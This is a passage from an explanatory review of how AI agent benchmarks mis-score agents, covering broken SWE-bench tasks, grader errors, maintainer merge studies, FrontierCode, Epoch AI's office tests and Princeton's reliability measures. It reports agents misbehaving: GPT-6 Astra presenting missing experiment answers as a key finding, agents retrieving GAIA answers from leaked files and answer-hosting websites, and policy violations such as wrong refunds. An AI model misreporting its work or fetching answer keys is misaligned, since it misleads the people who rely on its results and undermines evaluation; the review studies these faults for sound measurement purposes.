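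This makes the highest scores hard to interpret. The 95.5% that R&D World listed for Claude Mythos 5 would mean it failed about 23 of the 500 problems. Even if all of those failures were on faulty problems, the model must have passed about 60 of the 82. Some of those passes may be legitimate, since a good programmer can sometimes guess a name from the surrounding code. But an agent that had never seen the original fixes would be at a disadvantage on these problems, however well it programmed, so the last ten or fifteen points on the benchmark are poor evidence of programming skill.

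In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in much the same way. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken too. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers found 249.

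The engineers and the AI agents disagreed most about tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, the AI agents in 4.1%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was poorly suited to finding such tests because it covered only problems that a model often failed, and overly lenient tests would mostly belong to problems that models solve.

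### Wrong verdicts on other benchmarks

Other agent benchmarks have similar faults. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post by the creators of the 43-item Agentic Benchmark Checklist, reports the results of applying the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, and seven had graders that could misjudge whether the agent had succeeded. When the checklist's creators added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, 24% of the agents on its leaderboard changed rank.

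They also found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. GPT-4o scored lower, at 35.2%. When the right response is to refuse a customer's request, the grader's reference database is identical to the original one. If the task also requires no particular string in the messages, an agent that never replies gets full marks. Refusing a request that the policy forbids is a skill, but this grader can't distinguish it from silence. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

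In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 published runs by agents that operate websites and desktop programs, all of which graders had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Agent had in fact succeeded | Task was broken | Wrong verdicts |
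|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office workflows) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat ran into a search engine error and then a test meant to block bots. Because each benchmark had so few runs, some differences between rows may be due to chance, and the overall error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%.

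If these runs are typical, an agent with a reported success rate of 40% actually succeeded on about 46% of its tasks, since roughly a tenth of its recorded failures were successes. Wrong passes would lower that estimate, but Dong and colleagues sampled only failures and so could not count them. The checklist's creators found a wrong pass in WebArena, whose LLM judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a journey that takes 63 minutes. As agents improve, they stop failing the sound tasks but keep failing the broken ones, so wrong verdicts make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

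A benchmark's tools can also be faulty. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared the documentation of 34 tools in four benchmarks with what the tools did, and confirmed seven defects. In τ²-bench, the tool that adds data to a mobile phone plan should refuse if the line is suspended, but the code that checks for this is disabled. In a trial call, the tool added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and created an $80 bill.

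MedAgentBench simulates a hospital's electronic records. When the agent adds something to a record, the benchmark replies that the request was "executed successfully", but its code never changes any record. The grader only checks whether the agent sent the right request. The MedAgentBench paper discloses this simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it, so an agent that checked the record afterwards would find its entry missing with no explanation.

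It is unclear how much these tool defects affect published scores. Bellibatlu and colleagues found two defects in τ²-bench, but none of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers either one. They had to construct special runs to show that the grader would reward an agent for topping up a suspended line, and would fail the agent if the tool worked as documented.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

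When programmers want to change an open-source project, they submit a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers to decide whether to merge patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one maintains Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one maintains pytest (a testing tool).

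The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and 265 of them had passed the automated tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. It mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged at the time, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. A decision to merge evidently depends partly on who makes it. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's result by the human one:

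$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{share of patches the maintainers accepted}}{0.68}$$

A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. With this adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The models' adjusted scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automated grader, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment.

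The "roughly half" figure is imprecise because METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. That rate is based on only 47 patches, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the patches that passed the tests. Dividing that by 0.55 and by 0.81 gives adjusted acceptance rates of about 68% and 46%, so the adjusted share they would reject is between a third and a little over half.

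Another of METR's measures suggests that taste explains only part of the gap. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and METR counted those they rated at 80% or more. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, so it is more lenient and less erratic than a yes-or-no decision. The models still scored about half as high as they did with the automated grader.

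Maintainers who rejected a patch gave a main reason:

- It didn't fix the problem, or the fix had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

A patch rejected for either of the first two reasons should have failed the tests. Only rejections for poor code show what tests leave unmeasured when they are right to pass a patch. The "roughly half" figure combines all three reasons, so it overstates how much good tests miss. METR gives the breakdown for each model only as a chart, which shows that models with nearly equal success rates can differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse by the maintainers' standards than the Anthropic models' code.

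METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Some conditions favoured the agents, however, since the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for. METR also found that merge rates had risen more slowly than test scores, but that finding is weak because the difference is no longer significant when the comparison includes only models that were the best at their release.

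### How FrontierCode turns a merge decision into a score

METR's method requires maintainers to read new patches for each new model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to collect maintainers' judgment once and then apply it automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of Cognition's benchmark, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects.

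More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and listed what they would look for when reviewing a solution. Some items are blockers, which a patch must satisfy before the maintainer would merge it. The others, such as readability, affect only the score. A patch that fails any blocker gets zero, and any other patch gets a weighted share of the items it satisfies:

$$\text{score} = \left(\prod_j b_j\right) \times \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

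Here $b_j$ is 1 if the patch satisfies blocker $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, $c_k$ is defined the same way for item $k$ on the list, and $w_k$ is that item's weight. In the first version, each model attempted every task five times, and Lu and colleagues averaged the results.

Several of the checks address faults auditors found in SWE-bench. A language model can adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so that the grader doesn't reject a patch over a name like `get_annotation`. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes on broken code wouldn't have caught the bug. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. A language model reads the patch and applies the maintainer's written instructions to judge qualities that no program can check.

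In one task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines with the old method. Both methods currently print to the same place, so the program's output is correct and the patch would have passed ordinary tests of that output. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` prints, the first line of a long warning would appear in a different place from the rest. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

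Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers than the first version. Its reference solutions modify 67% more files on average than those in FrontierCode 1.1, the version in between. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in related code, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Points lost |
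|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models much more clearly, with scores spanning 28 points instead of 11. SWE-2 drops from third place to sixth. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison.

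Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% on FrontierCode means that at least 49.1% of its attempts cleared every blocker, since no patch can score more than 100%. The share was probably higher, because patches that clear the blockers can still lose points on other items. The score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of its patches. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In the first version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. FrontierCode is therefore better evidence of which model writes more acceptable code than of how much of a project's work an agent could take over.

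Cognition also keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, which is reasonable given what happened to SWE-bench Verified, but nobody else can audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page rates that version "Not enough info". The main published evidence for the grader's accuracy is also unclear, because Lu and colleagues first describe an 81% improvement over other benchmarks as a reduction in wrong passes and later as a reduction in both wrong passes and wrong failures.

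### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI used a similar approach for office work. It gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score is the percentage of items on a grading list that the work satisfied, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

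The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, consider that a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. An automated check for whether the experiment had run and the report existed would have passed this work.

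In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported a new round in November. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. A plain success rate would have been 0% for all six models, hiding this difference.

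The 17-point difference is weak evidence of how much better Fable 5.2 is at office work in general. With so few tasks, one or two that happen to suit a particular model can shift the average a lot, and the standards are those of a single employer. Epoch also removes tasks that models have learned to do. It dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test focused on work that still needs people, but it also holds the scores down as models improve.

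### Cost, subjectivity and what they buy

Automated tests became standard because they take little effort to reuse. FrontierCode keeps most of that advantage, but its first version took maintainers more than 40 hours per task, or at least 6,000 hours in total. OSWorld took less than a third of that time to create and has more than twice as many tasks. METR and Epoch AI spend less time on construction but need people to grade every new model by hand, so neither could easily supply the scores that companies publish at each release.

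Subjectivity is a weaker objection to human review than it seems, because SWE-bench's tests also contain one person's arbitrary choices. The programmer who fixed pyreverse could have given the new function any name, but every agent must use the chosen name to pass the tests. Maintainers do disagree, as the 68% acceptance rate for human patches shows, and a different maintainer might not have made the `LOG_WARNING` rule a blocker. But researchers can at least measure that disagreement by having maintainers judge work whose quality is already known, as METR did.

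A sensible compromise is to score every run with automated tests and have maintainers review a sample. METR needed only 95 problems to estimate the average gap between test results and maintainers' judgments with a standard error of 2.7 points, not counting uncertainty in its human baseline. But each new model would need its own review, because the gap can differ between models with almost the same test scores, as it did for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

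## The Princeton reliability study: running the same task again

Most of the scores discussed so far come from running an agent once on each task. A language model can behave differently each time it attempts the same task, so one success may be partly luck. A company that uses an agent to handle refunds needs it to work on every request. Researchers can test whether it does by giving the agent the same task several times, as Yao and colleagues did when they introduced τ-bench in 2024. In 2026 a group at Princeton University extended the idea to twelve measures of reliability.

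### At least one success, or all of them

Researchers use both pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs at a task succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does. Pass@k makes sense when results are easy to check, because a programmer with good tests can generate several patches and keep one that works. Pass^k suits customer service better, since the agent gets one attempt per customer.

To estimate either measure, researchers run a task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. They then work out what would happen if they drew $k$ of those $n$ runs at random:

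$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five runs. Three of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. Only one pair contains no success, so pass@2 is 0.9. Squaring the success rate of 0.6 would give 0.36 for pass^2, which is too high on average because squaring allows a successful run to be paired with itself.

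Agents with the same success rate can differ greatly on these measures. One agent might always solve the same eight of ten tasks, while another has an 80% chance of solving each of the ten. Both have a success rate of 0.80. The steady agent's pass^4 is also 0.80, but the erratic agent's is $0.8^4$, or 0.41. The steady agent is easier to work with, since its owner can find the two tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

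Real agents fall somewhere in between. GPT-4o passed 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. With the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have been more reliable on some tasks than on others. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) mistakenly quotes this result as "25% pass@8", which would be the chance of at least one success in eight runs.

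Some newer benchmarks use pass^k as their main score. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* tested 18 models on office tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with a pass^5 of 52%.

### The twelve measures

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or that it is bad at the tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures of reliability designed not to depend on the success rate. They cover four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

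| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all pass or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether runs take similar amounts of money, time and tool calls |
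| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, relative to normal |
| Robustness | Environment | Success rate when data formats and tool names change, relative to normal |
| Robustness | Prompts | Success rate on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident about its successes than its failures |
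| Predictability | Brier score | Both of these at once |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs that break no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Outcome consistency starts from $\hat{p}_t$, the share of runs at task $t$ that succeeded. With $T$ tasks:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t-1\right)^2$$

An agent that succeeds in three of five runs has $\hat{p}_t = 0.6$, so the task scores $(1.2-1)^2 = 0.04$. Four successes in five score 0.36. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

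This formula dates from the June version of the paper. The earlier preprint mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with three. Outcome consistency figures quoted from the preprint are therefore too low.

Resource consistency depends on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a set $R$ of resources, such as cost, time and tool calls:

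$$C_{\text{res}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\right)$$

If each resource typically varies by 20% of its mean between runs, the score is $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82. If it varies by 50%, the score is 0.61.

For predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each run how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. To compute calibration, they sort the $N$ answers into $B$ groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ with its success rate $\bar{y}_b$:

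$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\right|$$

Suppose an agent is 90% confident about ten tasks and passes six, and 50% confident about another ten and passes four. The gaps between its confidence and its success rate are 0.3 and 0.1, so its calibration is 0.80. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. The discrimination measure covers this by pairing each success with each failure and computing the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Random confidence values would score about 0.5.

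The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare but severe violations.

### How the researchers tested 15 models

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Each attempted 165 GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after the group dropped the 24 with known errors. The group planned five runs per task.

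The group set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where possible. Output can still vary at zero, because server load affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change a word. Models that reason at length before answering have no such setting, so they ran with their providers' defaults. Differences in consistency between reasoning models and other models may partly reflect these different settings.

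The study tested robustness to wording by having GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One version of a question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower was "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". The rewrites were meant to keep the meaning, but the paper describes no human check that they did. Another version of this question names France and Paris, which solves part of the task for the agent.

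In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. According to the published pseudocode, the agent sees few of these faults because the program that injects them also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls.

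The group also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers. A file in the agent's working folder contained them, the paths of attached files revealed the name of the benchmark, and some agents went to websites that host copies of the answers. The June results come from a scaffold that blocks these routes. Leaks can affect consistency as well as the success rate, since an agent that finds the answers in some runs but not in others will look erratic.

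### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of model releases brought large gains in success rates but only small gains in reliability. They found that reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton publishes the numbers on an online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table compares three of the models. The τ-bench rows come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The GAIA rows come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page.

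| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **τ-bench:** success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to prompts | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| **GAIA:** success rate | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
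| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Robustness to prompts | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

#### How slow the gains are

Averaged over both benchmarks, the success rate rose by 54 points between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, while overall reliability rose only from 0.69 to 0.84. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the reliability score starts so high. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.69 on reliability while failing 83% of its tasks. GPT-5.5 closed about 65% of the gap between Claude 3 Haiku's success rate and a perfect score, and about 48% of the same gap for reliability, so reliability still improved less, but not dramatically less.

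Outcome consistency needs a similar correction. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.84 and GPT-5.5 only 0.60, which fits the paper's finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. A simpler explanation is that Claude 3 Haiku nearly always fails. An agent with an overall success rate of $p$ can't score below $(2p-1)^2$ on this measure, and that minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku but 0.07 for GPT-5.5. Rescaling each score so that its minimum becomes 0 gives Claude 3 Haiku 0.64 and GPT-5.5 0.57, which removes most of the gap. The three agents with the highest overall reliability on GAIA get 0.76 to 0.82 on this scale, so the best agents have become more consistent, though the published measure partly obscures the improvement.

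The τ-bench figures for these three models fit three runs per task, not the five the paper implies. GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 passes in 78 attempts (26 tasks, three runs each), and no whole number of passes in 130 attempts (five runs each) gives that percentage. The consistency scores also match three runs per task to the third decimal. They correspond to mixed results on seven tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5, so the rise from 0.76 to 0.83 reflects a difference of only two tasks.

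By these counts, GPT-5.5 passed every run on either 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks, so its pass^3 was 69% or 73%, compared with a success rate of 79.5%. For GPT-5.2, pass^3 was 46% or 50%, compared with a success rate of 60.3%.

Agents vary between runs in how they work as well as in whether they succeed. Every agent on the dashboard scored higher for consistency in its mix of actions than in their order, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern. Some of that gap is built into the measures, because two runs with the same order must have the same mix, but runs with the same mix can differ in order. The variation in resource use is easier to interpret. GPT-5.5's use of money, time and calls typically varied by around 17% of the mean on τ-bench and 50% on GAIA, where agents search the live web and may find different things each time.

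#### Sensitivity to wording

Five of the 15 agents lost more than a quarter of their GAIA successes when the instructions were reworded. Even the agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77 on this measure, so its success rate fell from 68.5% to about 53%. The effect was smaller for most recent models on τ-bench, probably because a misread request there can lead to only a few possible actions, while on GAIA it can lead to a completely different search.

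Nearly all agents scored above 0.9 for robustness to faults, and Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models can handle technical failures but not rewording. The design of the fault test may explain much of the high scores, since agents got an error in only about one call in 48, so the study is weak evidence that agents handle broken tools well. It is decent evidence that wording matters, though some rewrites may have changed the task.

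#### Confidence

Rabanser and colleagues report that newer models are better calibrated and suggest that better training has reduced overconfidence. The GAIA results support them. GPT-5.2 succeeded on only 33.2% of questions but scored 0.81 for calibration, so its average confidence must have been below about 52%.

Calibration on τ-bench may have improved just because the models succeeded more often, without any change in their confidence. An agent that gave 90% as its confidence on every task would score 0.31, 0.70 and 0.89 at the three success rates in the table, close to the models' actual scores of 0.33, 0.73 and 0.89. The paper's charts show severe overconfidence on τ-bench for all agents, with modest improvement only in newer Claude models.

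Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The agent with the highest GAIA success rate, 79.2%, scored 0.57 for discrimination, barely better than guessing. Its confidence would be little help to a user who wanted to check only the doubtful answers.

#### Rule-breaking

GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, also checked the runs for violations such as wrong refunds or skipped identity checks. On τ-bench, it found at least one violation in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's runs and 6% of GPT-5.5's. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. But GPT-5.5's average severity was 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so at least one of its five runs with violations contained a high-severity one. GPT-4o is much older than many of the models it judged, so Mialon and colleagues' objection to weak judges may apply.

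### Reliability on longer tasks

GAIA and τ-bench tasks are fairly short, and longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need to finish them: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Each model attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs.

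With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, 59.8% and 50.5% on the next two groups by length, and 52.1% on the longest. The decline depended heavily on the type of work. On a score that gives credit for completed parts of a task, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some documents that take a person 45 minutes to an hour to process need only four to eight tool calls, so human completion time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an agent.

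Results on short tasks can also be poor predictors of results on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks (75.8% and 74.7%) but were 20 points apart on the longest (34.3% and 54.5%). However, Khanal and colleagues overstate how much the rankings changed. They say Llama 3.3 70B rose from about fifth place to third or fourth, but in their own table it rose from seventh to sixth.

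The study's main weakness is that it hardly measures repeatability. Khanal and colleagues define a "reliability decay curve" as pass^k plotted against task length, but their main results give the ordinary success rate. They ran every task three times, so they could have reported pass^3. Their results therefore show that agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but not that they become more erratic.

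Khanal and colleagues' results only weakly support their claim that success falls faster on longer tasks than it would if errors occurred independently at each step. If a task takes four times as many steps, independent errors would turn a success rate of $p$ into $p^4$. Khanal and colleagues apply this calculation to Qwen3 30B, which scored 22.2% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, below the predicted 33.0%. But eight of the ten models did better on those tasks than the same calculation predicts.

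They also report that the variance of success more than doubles on longer tasks for the four best models, and they interpret this as a sign of capability. But they measure variance between tasks, not between runs of the same task, and for pass-or-fail results that variance is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on the two shorter groups to 83.2% on the two longer ones, which raises $p(1-p)$ from 0.057 to 0.140, a factor of 2.4, compared with the reported factor of 2.6. Most of the finding therefore follows from the lower success rate, because $p(1-p)$ increases as $p$ falls from near 100% toward 50%.

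### Whether reliability adds anything to capability

Imperfect agents with equal success rates can fail in very different ways. One objection to this research is that better agents will be reliable anyway, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can be certain of success every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but argue that real ones are far from perfect and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

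The dashboard only partly supports them. The six agents with the highest success rates also have the six highest overall reliability scores, and the rank correlation between the two measures across all 15 agents is 0.88. The overall score therefore adds little to a ranking by success rate, but its components add more. Of two agents that answered about a third of the GAIA questions correctly (34.4% and 33.2%), one lost nothing when the instructions were reworded and the other lost 27% of its successes. That difference would matter to a buyer, but neither the success rate nor the overall reliability score would show it.

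Consistency may also not always be good. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be a bad one, and an agent that can solve a problem in several ways may cope better when one of them is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or reweight any measure that doesn't suit their purpose. For the agent with the highest average success rate, 80.0%, leaving out the two measures of how similar its actions are across runs would raise overall reliability by only about 0.01. These two measures compare an agent's runs with each other rather than with a reference solution, so they avoid the problem that made early benchmark designers give up grading the path.

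The tests are also narrow, which is a more serious limitation. The study covers two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. Changing the scaffold can nearly halve a model's GAIA score, so it could plausibly also change the model's consistency or its sensitivity to wording. The study uses only 26 τ-bench tasks, so each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of the success rate.

Engineers in other fields use a stricter definition of reliability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and evidence gathered under those conditions. Rabanser and colleagues agree that their own scores don't meet this standard, because nobody can yet specify the full range of requests an agent will face. Their measures can help compare agents, but they don't predict how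 often an agent will fail in a particular company.

A company can estimate that by repeating its own tasks, but it needs far more than five runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. To show that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row.

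## Scoring the steps: progress rates and step-level labels

Repeated runs show how often an agent succeeds, but each failed run still counts as zero, whether the agent stopped one step short or never got started. For more detail, researchers have measured how far the agent got, whether each of its actions was right, and whether its written reasoning was sound. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

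### How far the agent got

AgentBoard (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a progress rate beside the success rate. Its creators split tasks into subgoals and checked after every step which ones the agent had met. Let $f(s_i, g_k)$ be 1 if the state after step $i$ meets subgoal $g_k$, and 0 otherwise. With $K$ subgoals, progress after step $t$ is:

$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k)$$

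Because of the maximum, an agent keeps the credit for its best moment even if it later undoes the work.

Gioacchini, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *AgentQuest*, used a progress rate that can also fall. One of their tasks is the game Mastermind, where the agent has to guess a four-digit code and each digit in the right place is a milestone. If the code is 5618 and the agent guesses 2318, its progress is 0.5. They added a repetition rate to show when an agent is going in circles:

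$$\text{repetition rate} = \frac{t - |A_t|}{T - 1}$$

Here $t$ is the number of actions so far, $|A_t|$ is how many of them were distinct, and $T$ is the number of steps in the run. An agent that guesses 1234, 2143, 1234 and 5618 has repeated itself once in three opportunities, so its rate is 0.33.

They tried both measures on an agent built on GPT-4, with 15 runs of each of four tasks and a limit of 60 steps.

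| Task | Success rate | Progress rate | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind | 47% | 62% | 32% |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 20% | 46% | 81% |
| Household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) | 86% | 74% | 6% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 8% | 22% |

In Mastermind, the agent rarely repeated a guess in the first 22 steps and got about 55% of the digits right. Then it began repeating old guesses and stopped improving. Gioacchini and colleagues changed the agent so that its repetition rate fell to zero, and its success rate rose to 60%, a gain of only two games out of 15. They couldn't have worked out what to change from the success rate alone. Repetition isn't always a fault, though. In the puzzles, the agent made progress partly by asking slight variations of the same question.

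In the household row, average progress is 12 points lower than the success rate, which would be impossible if every completed task had a progress of 100%. The milestones for these tasks are a sequence of actions, so the agent most likely completed some tasks by a different route and got no credit for it.

TheAgentCompany (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company, combines progress and success in one score. Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points, and half of the score depends on finishing:

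$$S = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times S_{\text{full}}$$

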